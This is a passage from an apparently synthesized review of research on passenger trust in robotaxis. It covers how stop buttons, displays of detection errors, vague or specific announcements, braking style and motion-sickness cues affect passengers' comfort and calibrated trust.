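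The participants began with what Ma and colleagues call "faith" in self-driving cars, but wanted information during the ride before they would fully trust one. They preferred voice, which builds on skills they already have. They doubted that touch signals would help unless the meaning was clear and they could act on it. The objects used in the study may have made touch seem less useful than it could be, since a buzzing box on a table gives little idea of how a well-designed seat could indicate direction.

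Ma and colleagues argue that designers should also consider dignity. Passengers wanted to stay connected to their surroundings and feel some control. A car can undermine this by saying too much or too little, because constant commentary is patronizing to a capable adult and silence leaves her knowing less than the sighted passenger beside her.

### A button to stop the car

*Development and evaluation of passenger assistance system concepts to reduce passenger discomfort* identifies both information and influence over the car as things a passenger lacks. Alerts give her only information. A stop button or a way to call support could give her some influence, and something to do when an alert worries her.

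Avgousti tested this idea with two buttons. One made the car slow down for a while, and the other reversed its decision, making it stop if it was driving or drive on if it was stopping. Participants rode first without buttons or explanations, then with buttons, and finally with both. Of the 36 participants, 32 ranked the last ride as the least uncomfortable. But everyone took the rides in the same order, so they may simply have got used to the car.

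Avgousti measured trust only after the final ride, so the experiment can't show whether the buttons raised it. The 17 people who spoke positively about the buttons trusted the car more than the others did (5.0 compared with 4.4 out of 7). The buttons may have increased their trust, or people who already trusted the car may have viewed everything about it more favourably.

Participants pressed the buttons about seven times on average in the ten-minute final ride, although the simulated car could handle all five obstacles by itself. Needless stops could cause crashes on a real street. No robotaxi should have a button that makes the car ignore an obstacle, because it would be dangerous.

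Passengers may not use a stop button when they should. On the last ride at Virginia Tech, the car did not stop for the inflatable pedestrian and hit it at about 10 mph. No alert sounded, and the screens showed no pedestrian. Every volunteer had been told about the stop button within reach of the back seat, but only one pressed it, later explaining, "I hit the button to try and save him."

The others had reasons not to press the button, since they knew they were on a test track and the pedestrian was obviously a balloon. Some thought the button was for emergencies inside the car, such as a passenger falling ill. Inattention may also have played a part. Usable video exists for only 17 people, but five of the six with screens alone showed no reaction before the impact, and several people with screens were staring at them. All the volunteers had the button, so the study can't show whether it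 made them feel safer either. The results do suggest that a car shouldn't depend on passengers to catch its mistakes.

There is even less evidence about support lines. In DLR's study, telling people that the shuttle had contacted technical assistance raised their understanding only slightly, from 3.39 to 3.56, and the difference was not statistically significant. But reading that someone is helping the shuttle is different from being able to talk to that person. A support line's value also depends on how quickly someone answers and whether passengers can find the line. One of the researchers in Deng and He's study had difficulty finding it.

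Information without control makes some passengers more anxious. The sighted participant who worried about missing sounds said that announcements about turns and pedestrians made the ride feel less safe. However, the evidence doesn't show that accurate information makes passengers more anxious on average. Anxiety in Du's experiment was no higher with explanations than without, and letting people approve or reject the car's action did not reduce it. Perceived safety did not fall as Colley and colleagues added more announcements. None of these participants was in real danger, though.

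The kind of control also matters. Passengers in a Waymo can ask the car to pull over, which helps if they feel ill or want to get out. That would have been the wrong control in the Cruise crash, because the car did further harm by pulling over.

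## What happens when passengers see the car's detection errors

A self-driving car's software makes many small mistakes that don't affect the ride. It may label a car as a van, or a pedestrian as a cyclist, and still brake gently and in time. If the cabin display shows these labels as the software produces them, mistakes that put nobody at risk may frighten a passenger. If the display hides the mistakes, she may trust the car more than she should, because everything she sees on the screen is correct.

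Designers can hide errors without meaning to deceive anyone. Smoothing the display to stop a pedestrian's figure from flickering also hides how often the software failed to detect that person. A vague message such as "slowing for traffic" can hide a misidentification because it stays true however the software has classified the object.

### Vague and specific announcements

*A transparency paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, University of Oxford, 2025) tested whether passengers are better off with vague explanations. Thirty-nine people aged 18 to 59 took three rides in a virtual-reality simulator, each lasting 4 to 5.5 minutes. A voice announced what was on the road and explained the car's actions, for example that it was stopping because a cyclist had stopped in its lane. Participants sat behind a steering wheel but could not take over.

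On the vague ride, the voice called traffic lights "traffic signs", pedestrians "road users" and everything else that moved a "vehicle", so passengers couldn't notice if the software had confused a car with a van. On the other two rides, the voice used specific words. On one, it got 1 of 22 announcements wrong, calling a car a van. On the other, it got 12 of 24 wrong, for instance calling a pedestrian a cyclist and describing a green traffic light as switched off.

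The researchers added these errors to the announcements, but they never changed how the car drove. On every ride, the car stayed below 30 mph, obeyed the rules and avoided collisions. Each person took all three rides, in varying order, and could press a button if they felt confused, anxious or unsafe.

| | Vague | Specific, 1 error in 22 | Specific, 12 errors in 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety (1–7) | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
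| Anxiety (1–7) | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over (1–7) | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses per ride | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

Anxiety was significantly higher on the ride with 12 errors than on the vague ride (p = 0.003) or the ride with one error (p = 0.01). Perceived safety differed significantly only between the rides with one error and 12 errors (p = 0.017). The vague ride had almost the same average safety rating as the ride with one error, but the test compared how each person ranked the rides, and the vague ride did not rank reliably higher than the ride with 12 errors. The wish to take over differed significantly only between the vague ride and the ride with 12 errors (p = 0.017).

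Omeiza and colleagues had expected the vague ride to feel safest. Since it didn't, they conclude that passengers prefer specific explanations when the car is nearly always right. The ratings of 4.93 and 4.89 are too close to show this preference, but the comments support it better. Ten people described the explanations with one error as plausible, compared with two for the vague ones, and six found the vague ones unintelligible. The wording may explain some of this, since "traffic sign" is an odd name for a red light.

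One participant's response showed how hidden errors could lead to overtrust. When the car's voice used general words, this person felt the car had "a better understanding of the surroundings". Its understanding was no better, but the voice never said anything a passenger could recognize as wrong.

On the ride with 12 errors, another participant wanted to look at the buildings but kept watching the road to check that the car was making the right decisions. For this person, the errors took away part of the benefit of not driving. Others were less troubled, including one who felt slightly anxious on hearing a pedestrian described as a cyclist but still felt safe in the car.

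Omeiza and colleagues acknowledge that a car that gets half its announcements wrong is unrealistic, and they tested nothing between one error in 22 and one in two. The study therefore can't show how many errors passengers will tolerate. It also doesn't show whether they react to the share of errors or the number. The ride with one error had about five announcements a minute. At those rates, a 20-minute trip would have about 100 announcements and four or five errors.

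Designers could avoid many of these errors by using a word that covers all the likely possibilities. Suppose the software estimates a 55% chance that the figure ahead is a pedestrian, a 40% chance that it is a cyclist and a 5% chance that it is something else. If those estimates are accurate, "a pedestrian is crossing" will be wrong 45% of the time and "someone is crossing" only 5% of the time. The second message still explains the stop, and it is easier to understand than "road user". A broader word wouldn't help when the car stops for a plastic bag that it has mistaken for a person.

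Errors hidden from passengers can still be shown to others. Omeiza and colleagues point out that detailed logs help developers improve the software, and that remote operators may need to know about a car's imperfections to recognise when to step in.

### When wrong explanations make the driving look worse

A much larger experiment confirms that people judge a car by its explanations. In *What Did My Car Say?* (2024), Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues showed 232 people in the United States short videos of simulated rides, with the car's explanations spoken aloud and written on the dashboard. Each scene had three versions, and the car drove identically in all of them, always lawfully and competently.

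| | Correct | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example, as the car brakes for a pedestrian | "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road" | "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road" | "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road" |
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in its driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

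When the car got only the reason wrong, viewers' confidence in its driving fell by about 1.5 points, even though they could see that it drove the same way. When the car also misdescribed its action, they lost more confidence if the action it described would have caused an accident. All differences between versions were statistically significant (p < 0.001).

Kaufman and colleagues found the effect on confidence in the driving surprising, but it may be rational. A viewer who sees a pedestrian but hears the car describe a cyclist knows that some part of the car has made a mistake, but can't tell whether the mistake is confined to the voice or also affects the driving software. Misclassifications contributed to a death in the Tempe crash, but in a car that runs a separate detector just for the screen, a wrong label might be unrelated to the driving.

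The size of the effect would probably be different on a real ride. Participants saw each scene in all three versions, which made the wrong explanations stand out, and two-thirds of the videos contained an error. Most participants were young (average age 23.6), and the videos lasted no more than 30 seconds.

Warning passengers about errors in advance may reduce the loss of trust. *Building Trust in Highly Automated and Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) cites older research on automation in which trust fell after small errors that didn't affect overall performance. It also cites evidence that such errors hardly affected the trust of people who already knew what the system could and couldn't do. A robotaxi company could tell first-time riders that the screen sometimes mislabels people, but it would also have to give a true explanation of why this doesn't make the ride dangerous.

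### Three days with an imperfect display

Passengers might get used to a display that makes mistakes. In *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025) had 50 people in the United States watch a simulated commute every morning and evening for three days. The researchers had filmed six eight-minute drives through Ulm from the front passenger seat. The evening videos followed the morning's 2.5 km route in reverse.

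Software coloured vehicles blue, people red and traffic signs yellow, and put icons above pedestrians' heads to show whether it expected them to cross. The researchers left its mistakes in. They used three models, whose published scores were good but far from perfect:

- The segmentation model, which did the colouring, had an average overlap of 86.1% between the areas it marked and the true ones.
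- The model that predicted crossing had an average precision of 83.1%.
- The model that located people's heads and limbs had an average precision of 71.9%.

These scores come from benchmarks, so they don't show how often the display was wrong in the Ulm videos.

Average perceived safety rose from 0.94 on the first day to 1.60 on the third, on a scale from −3 to +3. Trust rose from 3.43 to 3.78 and then 3.92 out of 5. Self-rated awareness, measured with SART, and mental workload did not change. However, participants found the car slightly more predictable, and their average rating rose from 3.83 to 4.05 out of 5. That rating covers whether they understood why things happened, so they felt better informed in that respect.

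The study can't show that the display caused the rise, because it had no comparison group without the display. Participants all watched the same six recordings of one route in the same order. By the third day they knew the streets and the questionnaire, and had seen several rides end safely. The later recordings may also have contained easier scenes or fewer visible mistakes.

Trust can rise without any display of what the car detects. Walker, Steinke and colleagues (2020), in *Do engineer perceptions about automated vehicles match user trust?*, measured 62 people's general trust in automated vehicles before and after a driving simulator session. Trust rose from 4.13 to 4.36 out of 7, although the dashboard showed little more than the speed and the researchers paused each ride before participants could see how the car handled the situation ahead.

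Repetition doesn't always have this effect. Jansen and colleagues describe a simulator study by David Large and colleagues in which trust stayed stable over five days. That study can't replace the missing comparison group, because it used different rides and did not test a display of this kind. But it leaves open the possibility that the display in the Ulm videos helped.

Jansen and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure to the detection errors may have given participants more realistic expectations, but their figures don't establish this. Trust in the car grew between the first day and the third, although the models were no better. Participants may have trusted the car too little at the start or too much at the end. Telling which would require knowing how reliable the car was, and the car in the videos was only presented as self-driving.

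### What people noticed

Half of the 50 participants answered the open questions, and ten of them complained about incorrect graphics. The display marked a statue as a person, missed several people at a bus stop, and picked out a man on a moped only near the end. One participant wrote of a pedestrian whose icon kept changing, "I'm never sure if he is crossing or not". Another found the flickering icons distracting and reported headaches.

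Some participants got used to the display. One wrote on the second morning that the indicators were still distracting but becoming familiar. Others started to worry again when they noticed new mistakes, especially in the evening videos, where the software mistook many lights for signs. Participants ranked the blue colouring of vehicles first among the graphics. Jansen and colleagues think this is because it seemed more reliable than the pedestrian icons.

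Flicker is a poor way to show uncertainty. It shows passengers that the software's labels keep changing, but not how likely the current label is to be wrong. It may also make the car's detection look less reliable than it is. A segmentation model of this kind labels each video frame separately, while a robotaxi's tracker can keep following a person through a short gap in detection. If the display flickers while the tracker is still following the person, passengers see an error that never reached the driving software.

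A steady figure on the display can mislead passengers into thinking the car currently detects a person when the tracker is only estimating where that person is. A designer could draw the person as a faded outline whenever detection is lost. This would mark the estimate without flashing, though passengers would have to learn what the fading meant.

### How well people think cars detect pedestrians

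In the earlier study *Visualizing imperfect situation detection and prediction in automated vehicles*, Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2024) asked people what they believed about the car's abilities, with and without such a display. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the car "recognizes all pedestrians" perfectly in every situation.

In the first experiment, 76 people in the United States watched a drive through Ulm twice, once plain and once with graphics showing coloured objects, predictions and the car's planned path. Average agreement was 5.01 without the graphics and 4.83 with them, not a significant difference. Trust and perceived safety didn't change significantly either, but mental workload rose from 9.5 to 12.0 out of 20.

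On average, people leaned towards agreeing with a claim that isn't true of any known detector. This suggests overtrust, although some may just have meant that the car in the video seemed to be doing well.

In the second experiment, 22 people, mostly students, uploaded videos of situations they thought would be difficult for a self-driving car. The software added colours and pedestrian icons, and participants rated their own video with and without these additions.

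| Agreement that the car does this perfectly (1–7) | Plain video | With graphics |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises all pedestrians | 4.73 | 4.73 |
| Recognises all signs | 5.14 | 3.68 |
| Predicts all pedestrians' intentions | 4.77 | 3.86 |

Only the drop for signs was statistically significant (p = 0.007). Participants complained that the software had missed signs, so their opinion changed in line with the evidence. General trust stayed almost the same, at 3.11 without the graphics and 3.09 with them. Self-rated awareness rose from 16.4 to 20.3, a significant gain that did not appear in the larger first experiment.

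The display's many mistakes about pedestrians were false positives, which may explain the puzzling pedestrian rating. The display marked roadside posts as people, and also pictures of people on a passing bus. One participant found it "shocking" how many false pedestrians there were. But participants rated only whether the car recognises every real pedestrian, which it might do even if it also mistakes posts for people. The complaints about signs were mostly about false negatives, which directly contradict the claim that the car recognises every sign. A questionnaire should therefore have separate questions about how often the car misses people and how often it detects people who aren't there.

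Most of the uploaded videos included pedestrians or cyclists, and many showed large junctions. Few showed bad weather or darkness, although both make detection harder for cameras. Participants may have thought mainly about crowds, or they may have found it more convenient to film in dry weather and daylight.

### Displays that show doubt

A car can also indicate its uncertainty directly, so passengers don't have to infer it from mistakes. Most experiments on this have tested drivers who might need to take over, and the results conflict.

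Johannes Beller and colleagues showed drivers a simple symbol with human features when the automation was close to its limits. Trust and situation awareness increased. Tove Helldin and colleagues used a row of seven bars to show the car's ability to keep driving itself, and trust fell. Jansen and colleagues also describe a 2022 study in which Jakob Peintner and colleagues displayed the car's confidence about pedestrian crossings as a bar or a percentage. Both versions lowered trust and made people take longer to interact with the system.

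Jansen and colleagues suggest that Helldin's bars lowered trust because they didn't show what the car was uncertain about. Timing may matter too. A symbol that appears only near the system's limits implies that all is well the rest of the time, while a row of bars constantly reminds people that the car might fail.

Helldin's drivers who saw the bars trusted the car less, but Walker and colleagues report that they also took back control faster when they needed to. In a 2019 study by Alexander Kunze and colleagues, drivers who received continuous feedback about the automation's performance trusted it less in poor visibility, watched the road more and spent less time on other tasks. Their trust was calibrated in that it fell when the system became less reliable.

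A robotaxi passenger has less use for this information. She can't take over, so learning that a pedestrian detection has 70% confidence may only worry her. The information could be useful before the ride, when she can still decide not to travel in heavy rain, or during a long stop, when she may want to call support. Showing her a continuous percentage for each pedestrian seems hard to justify.

### Information that passengers can check

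Trust in a display also depends on whether people can compare it with what they see outside. *Effect of System Capability Verification on Conflict, Trust, and Behavior* (Woide, Colley and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 28 people in a simulator at Ulm. They sat in the driver's seat of a Level 4 car and didn't have to drive, but could abort a manoeuvre by pressing the brake.

The car travelled at up to 100 km/h on a two-lane country road, in fog that limited visibility to 50 metres. It overtook a slower vehicle four times, using a simulated radar that worked through the fog. Participants could not see whether the oncoming lane was clear, so they had to decide whether to trust the car.

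Half of the participants had a console display with a bird's-eye view of the road and any oncoming traffic. Within each half, some people met oncoming cars and some did not. Those who had the display and met oncoming cars could watch a car appear on it and then see the car come out of the fog. They aborted 18% of the overtaking maneuvers, while people in the other three groups aborted 68% on average.

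People who had the same display but met no oncoming cars trusted the car less than people with no display. They saw an empty lane on the screen and had no way to know whether it was really empty or the car couldn't detect oncoming traffic. The display correctly showed the vehicle ahead of them, but this evidently didn't convince them that it would also show an approaching one.

Each group had only seven people, so the exact percentages are unreliable. The sensors were also always right, so the experiment shows how checking can build deserved trust but not whether it exposes a bad system. Checking should do that too, since people have to see the street to notice a false or missing figure.

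A passenger in the back of a robotaxi can more easily check whether the screen correctly shows pedestrians beside the car than those ahead of it. Even if the screen is right about everyone on the pavement, she may not know how well the car detects a child in its path. If people generalise as little as Woide's participants did, seeing pedestrians at the side displayed correctly may not reassure her about the road ahead.

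Woide and colleagues recommend showing the bird's-eye view all the time, so that people learn what the system can detect before a difficult moment comes. This is an argument against a cabin screen that shows nothing until the car brakes sharply, because the passenger would first see the display when she is least able to check it. Showing road users only for the first few minutes of a ride, or throughout someone's first few rides, might be a reasonable compromise, but nobody appears to have tested it.

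### Raising trust and calibrating it

Most of these experiments measure whether trust goes up or down. Calibration depends on whether trust matches reliability, so researchers have to measure both. Walker and colleagues tried to do this for a small automated car that Dutch researchers were developing for a university campus. Three of its engineers rated how reliably the finished car would handle nine urban situations. Then 62 people encountered the same situations in a simulator and rated how sure they were that the car could handle them.

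Participants trusted the car significantly less than the engineers did in three situations, including a crosswalk. They trusted it significantly more in two, a junction and an uphill road where oncoming traffic was hard to see. The difference was not significant in the other four. The same people could overtrust the car in one place and undertrust it in another, a pattern that would have been lost if their trust had been averaged across situations.

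The comparison is only as reliable as the engineers' ratings, which were opinions about an unfinished car. The researchers also told participants to supervise the car, so the participants' role was not quite that of a passenger.

In *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023) varied reliability directly, though again with drivers. Thirty people used a simulated Level 3 car with a voice assistant that was always accurate for some of them and 67% accurate for the rest. Drivers with the accurate assistant took over faster when asked. They also complied with more of its takeover requests, but only when it waited to be asked for its reasons. Taylor and colleagues measured trust by what people did, which avoids some of the problems with questionnaires.

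A similar test for passengers would use two simulated cars that look the same. One detects nearly all pedestrians early and brakes gently, while the other often detects them late and has to brake hard. The display in each car must show what that car's own driving software has detected, so that visible errors are real evidence about the driving. Researchers would assign people at random to one of the cars, with or without a display, and ask how much they trusted it after several rides. The results might look like these invented ones:

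| Trust (1–7) | Reliable car | Unreliable car | Difference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 5.0 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 4.9 |
| Display A | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.2 | 5.9 |
| Display B | 5.6 | 4.0 | 1.6 | 4.8 |

The effect of a display on calibration is the change in the difference:

effect = (R₁ − U₁) − (R₀ − U₀)

Here R is trust in the reliable car and U is trust in the unreliable one; 1 marks rides with the display and 0 marks rides without it. For display A the effect is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, because it raises trust in both cars equally. For display B the effect is 1.6 − 0.2 = 1.4, because people trust the reliable car more and the unreliable one less. Researchers who looked only at average trust would prefer display A and conclude that display B was slightly worse than no display.

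None of the passenger studies had this design. Omeiza and Kaufman varied the errors in the explanations but kept the driving the same. They could therefore show that visible errors reduce confidence, but not whether people can use those errors to tell a good car from a bad one. Jansen and colleagues kept the software's quality fixed within each experiment.

Even a large difference in trust ratings wouldn't show that trust is at the right level, because a seven-point scale has no correct score for a car that brakes gently at 95% of crossings. Researchers could instead ask passengers to predict how many times in 100 similar crossings the car would have to brake hard. If the true number is five, someone who answers 20 undertrusts the car and someone who answers one overtrusts it. Asking the same question about rain, darkness and crowded streets would show whether passengers know when the car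 is likely to do worse.

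## Braking, anticipation and carsickness

Passengers learn something about the car from how it moves, even if they ignore the screen and hear no alerts. If the car slows early and gently for a pedestrian, they can infer that it detected the pedestrian in good time, while a sudden stop may make them doubt this. The same movements can cause carsickness, especially in passengers who are looking at a screen, so a display that reassures them may also make them feel ill.

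### How a late detection becomes a jolt

Deceleration is how quickly a car loses speed, and jerk is how quickly its acceleration or deceleration changes. A passenger can brace against the constant force of steady braking, but when jerk is high, the force arrives before she has braced. A car that reaches a deceleration of 2 m/s² in one second has a jerk of 2 m/s³, while one that reaches 6 m/s² in 0.3 seconds has a jerk of 20 m/s³.

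At 30 mph a car travels 13.4 metres per second. Its stopping distance is v²/2a and its stopping time is v/a, as in the earlier example of alerts.

| Stop from 30 mph | Gentle | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Deceleration | 2 m/s² | 6 m/s² |
| Distance | 45 m | 15 m |
| Time | 6.7 s | 2.2 s |
| Force needed to hold the passenger back, as a share of her weight | 20% | 61% |

The hard stop is 30 metres shorter, a distance the car covers in 2.2 seconds at 30 mph. If the car has 45 metres in which to stop and its software detects a pedestrian at once, it can brake gently. If the software takes 2.2 seconds longer, the car has to brake hard to stop in the same place. The deceleration it needs is

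a = v² / 2(D − vt)

where D is the distance available at the start and t is the delay. With 45 metres available, a delay of one second raises the deceleration from 2 to 2.8 m/s², and a delay of two seconds raises it to 4.9. The last moments of a delay therefore add the most to the jolt. If the car also stops closer to the pedestrian than it planned, the passenger may take the small gap for a near miss.

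A false detection can cause the same jolt. If a car travelling at 30 mph brakes at 6 m/s² for half a second before its software discards the object, it slows to about 23 mph, then releases the brakes. The passenger looks up and sees an empty road, but she would have felt the same braking if a real pedestrian had stepped forward and then back.

This makes riders' reports of sudden stops hard to interpret. Potter's *Jeremy Clarkson Exposes Alarming Flaws During Tesla Cybercab Ride* describes a ride the British broadcaster took in Texas for a newspaper column. Clarkson wrote that the car, which has no steering wheel or pedals, ran red lights and braked hard for obstacles that weren't there. He may be right that there were no obstacles, but a passenger can report only that he didn't see any.

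Hard braking can also injure people inside the car. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) reports that sudden braking and unpredictable manoeuvres injured test drivers in Waymo and Zoox vehicles, and that some needed months off work. *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* (Mogg, 2026) also attributes the injuries to hard braking. Test drivers spend far longer in the cars than passengers do, so these injuries don't show how likely a passenger is to get hurt.

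### Driving style and perceived safety

A car's driving style can determine whether a pedestrian makes a passenger uncomfortable. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025), 32 people continuously rated their comfort during calm and dynamic driving, with and without a pedestrian. The pedestrian made no difference to how low their comfort fell when the car drove calmly, but led to the worst discomfort of the experiment when it drove dynamically.

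Some participants said that the calm car's timely braking for the pedestrian increased their trust, and comfort generally rose once the car had stopped. Passengers can thus see from how a car responds to a pedestrian that it drives well, without any display. The two driving styles presumably differed in more than braking, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of braking.

Other research supports this, though less directly. *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Ksander de Winkel and colleagues that found a strong linear relationship between jerk and perceived ride quality. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), people who rode as drivers of a partly automated car tended to give lower safety ratings when jerk was higher. The researchers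 call that analysis exploratory and warn that it may not apply outside their test scenario. An expert interviewed for *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) suggested that people may perceive harsh braking as a loss of control, which could explain the lower ratings.

Engineers can train driving software to avoid jerk. The 2025 control system for signalised intersections learns by trial and error and is penalised for high jerk and abrupt changes of speed. But a car must still brake hard when someone runs into the road, and a strict limit on jerk, like the one on Uber's car in Tempe, makes that harder. Detecting people earlier makes the ride smoother without restricting emergency braking.

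### Following distance

Passengers also judge safety by the gap to whatever is ahead. Researchers often express this gap as a time headway, the distance divided by the car's speed. At 120 km/h, a headway of 0.3 seconds is only 10 metres.

*Development and evaluation of passenger assistance system concepts to reduce passenger discomfort*, the 2023 simulator study, tested whether giving passengers information could make short gaps to the car ahead less uncomfortable. It concerned passengers of human drivers, so its results apply only indirectly to robotaxis. In a pilot, nine people experienced a simulated motorway drive in which the cars ahead braked suddenly. Their average discomfort was 11.6 out of 15 when their car followed 0.5 seconds behind the one ahead, and 5.1 when it followed 1.5 seconds behind.

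Forty people took part in the main study, sitting in the front passenger seat beside a driver who secretly followed instructions. Each person rode once without help and once with one of five aids, so only eight people tried each aid:

- **Safety distance.** A bar on the road ahead was green if the gap was safe and red if it wasn't.
- **Driver attention.** A display showed how closely the driver was watching the road.
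- **Button.** The passenger could turn a bar red to signal to the driver that the gap felt too small.
- **Braking.** A display showed what the driver's foot was doing on the pedals.
- **Usual distance.** A bar showed the gap that the driver normally kept.

Across all five aids, discomfort was lower in 49% of cases than in the same situation without help, unchanged in 30% and higher in 22%. The average reduction was a small 0.3 standard deviations. The researchers judged the first three aids the most useful. The safety-distance bar reduced discomfort in some situations with medium or long headways, but not at the shortest headway. Five of its eight users found it very or extremely helpful. The button also helped at the shortest headway.

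The braking display did not reduce discomfort, and seemed to increase it at the shortest headway. The researchers suggest that passengers took it as a warning, or that it came too late to help them anticipate the braking. Both explanations could also apply to a robotaxi screen that lights up only when the car brakes.

The safety-distance result has a serious weakness. The researchers set the threshold so low that the bar stayed green throughout, even when the car was 10 metres, or 0.3 seconds, behind another at 120 km/h. They told passengers that red would mean the driver could no longer react in time, but people need more than 0.3 seconds to react. The bar therefore made passengers more comfortable with a gap that would be dangerous on a real road.

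A robotaxi could accurately show both its distance to a pedestrian and the distance it needs to stop, much as Lindemann's windshield display marked the stopping point. But a pedestrian, unlike a car ahead, may step into the gap from the side.

### Why passengers get carsick

According to the most widely accepted theory, people get motion sick when the movement they sense differs from the movement their brain expects. *The (in)effectiveness of anticipatory vibrotactile cues in mitigating motion sickness* (Reuten, Smeets and colleagues, 2023) uses this theory to explain why drivers, who know when they are about to brake or turn, suffer less than passengers.

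*Visually induced motion sickness correlates with on-road car sickness* cites an estimate that 46% of passengers get carsick, while drivers rarely do. *Vestibular time constant and individual susceptibility to motion sickness in real-world driving* cites an estimate that 6–10% of American adults riding in fully automated vehicles would often, usually or always feel at least somewhat sick.

Reading makes the mismatch worse because the page or screen looks still while the balance organs in the inner ear sense the car turning or braking. The reader also can't see the junction or red light that would have let her anticipate the turn or stop. In *Knowing What's Coming*, Kuiper, Bos and colleagues compared three levels of predictability and found that unpredictable motion causes more sickness.

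Some newer research traces the sickness mainly to conflicting information about which way is down, as Huang, Yao and Zhang (2025), in *SimPath*, explain for turns. The same physics applies to braking. The force of braking combines with gravity, so the direction that feels like "down" tilts by

angle = arctan(a / g)

where g is 9.8 m/s². That is about 12 degrees in the gentle stop and 31 degrees in the hard one, while a screen fixed to the seat in front stays upright in the passenger's view.

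A higher screen might let a passenger see the road while she reads. Walker and Gerlicher (2025), in *Demonstrating the Need for Application-Level Design Guidelines in In-Vehicle Augmented Reality*, had 40 people work in a moving car, once with a tablet on their lap and once with an Apple Vision Pro headset that displayed the content at head height. Sickness did not differ significantly between the two (p = 0.539). The headset's virtual window was opaque and blocked most of the road, so a high screen that people can see past might still help. They cite an earlier study in which a tablet at head height in front of the windshield did reduce symptoms.

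### Announcing a turn or stop

A cue just before a manoeuvre can give passengers some of the warning that drivers have. Several trials measured its effect by comparing sickness ratings from 0 (no problems) to 10 (vomiting). Reuten and colleagues summarise the difference as

R = (C − A) / (C + A)

where C is the sum of the ratings in the comparison session and A is the sum with advance cues. R is 0 if the cues make no difference and 1 if they prevent sickness completely. It converts to a percentage reduction of 2R / (1 + R).

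The first two trials in the table below used a sled that slid back and forth on a rail. In *Knowing what's coming*, Kuiper, Bos and colleagues announced the sled's movements with sound, while the 2023 experiment used vibration in the seat. In *Anticipatory cues can mitigate car sickness on the road*, Reuten, Yunus and colleagues (2024) compared vibration and speech in a car on a test track.

| Trial | Cue | People | R | Approximate reduction in sickness | Significant? |
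|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sled, 2020 | Sound | 20 | 0.10 | 18% | Yes |
| Sled, 2023 | Seat vibration | 20 | 0.03 | 6% | No |
| Car, 2024 | Speech | 14 | 0.10 | 18% | No |
| Car, 2024 | Seat vibration | 14 | 0.26 | 40% | Yes |

Participants sat in the back of the car with the view blocked. About a second before each manoeuvre, they heard "fast", "slow", "left" or "right", or felt a vibration in the matching part of the seat. They learned the four vibrations after feeling each one twice. A braking cue carries much less information than a vibration that describes traffic. Most participants preferred vibration to speech, which some found intrusive.

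Vibration may have worked better in the car because there was more to predict. The sled in the 2023 trial always moved forward first, while the car could speed up, slow down or change lanes in either direction. Participants' expectations may also have contributed. The comparison session on the sled included vibrations that came too late to be useful, but the one in the car had no cues, so participants in the car knew when they were getting help. Those participants were also all employees of Volvo, which helped fund the study.

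The 2023 experiment found no difference between cues given 0.33, 1 and 3 seconds ahead, but it was small and none of the cues had a clear effect. Participants preferred the one-second cues. Volvo also played sounds about a second before each manoeuvre to 20 people reading from a tablet, and they felt less ill with the sounds, according to Popular Science's *How self-driving vehicles of the future could curb carsickness*. Reuten and colleagues count a 2021 ambient-light experiment by Rebecca Hainich and colleagues among the trials in which cues significantly reduced sickness, but they warn that visual cues sometimes make it worse.

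The car trial used accelerations of about 2 m/s², as in the gentle stop. At 30 mph, a car travels 13.4 metres during a one-second warning. If it then needs 45 metres to brake gently, the warning must start about 58 metres before the stopping point. As with spoken alerts, this works only when the car can detect the reason for stopping well ahead. Advance cues can therefore make ordinary stops more comfortable, but they can't prepare passengers for sudden stops, which are the most likely to frighten them.

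### Moving dots and roads on screens

Phones and cabin screens can also show the car's motion while a passenger reads. Apple announced a feature that moves dots along the edges of an iPhone or iPad screen as the vehicle speeds up, slows or turns, according to MacRumors' *Apple to Reduce Motion Sickness With Vehicle Motion Cues on iPhone* (2024). Because the dots show the car's current motion, they may reduce the conflict between eyes and inner ear, but they don't show what the car will do next. A 9to5Mac writer found that they helped considerably but didn't fully prevent carsickness.

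A small road test provides only weak evidence that the dots reduce carsickness. In *Assessing the Effectiveness of iOS Motion Cueing Technologies in Autonomous Vehicles* (Rethnam and Zulkifli, 2026), 12 people used an iPad in the front passenger seat while being driven around a Malaysian university campus, six with the dots and six without. The average sickness score after the ride was 1.50 with the dots and 3.50 without, but the groups already differed by one point before the ride (1.83 and 2.83). Sickness fell by 0.33 points in the group with the dots and rose by 0.67 in the other. With six people in each group, one or two sensitive passengers could account for the difference.

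The main significance test Rethnam and Zulkifli report compares scores before and after the ride, so it can't show whether the dots worked. It also treats data from only 12 people as 192 pairs of scores, presumably by counting each questionnaire answer separately.

A larger trial gives better evidence for a similar idea. In *Motion Sickness Inhibition Technology for In-Car Displays and Smart Phones* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a robot drove 32 people around a test course, braking at up to 5.8 m/s². Participants watched videos on a phone or tablet, with or without an app that added a moving U-shaped frame and shifted the video as the car moved. The app reduced symptoms on both devices.

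In the first eight minutes, any screen made people sicker than no screen, and the app made no significant difference. On a phone, the app reduced sickness only from the ninth minute, and on a tablet only from the tenth. The minute-by-minute results cover only 20 of the 32 people. Li and Tang also report that a phone app using coloured signals and moving lane lines eased sickness with little effect on what people were doing, but worked less well in severe conditions.

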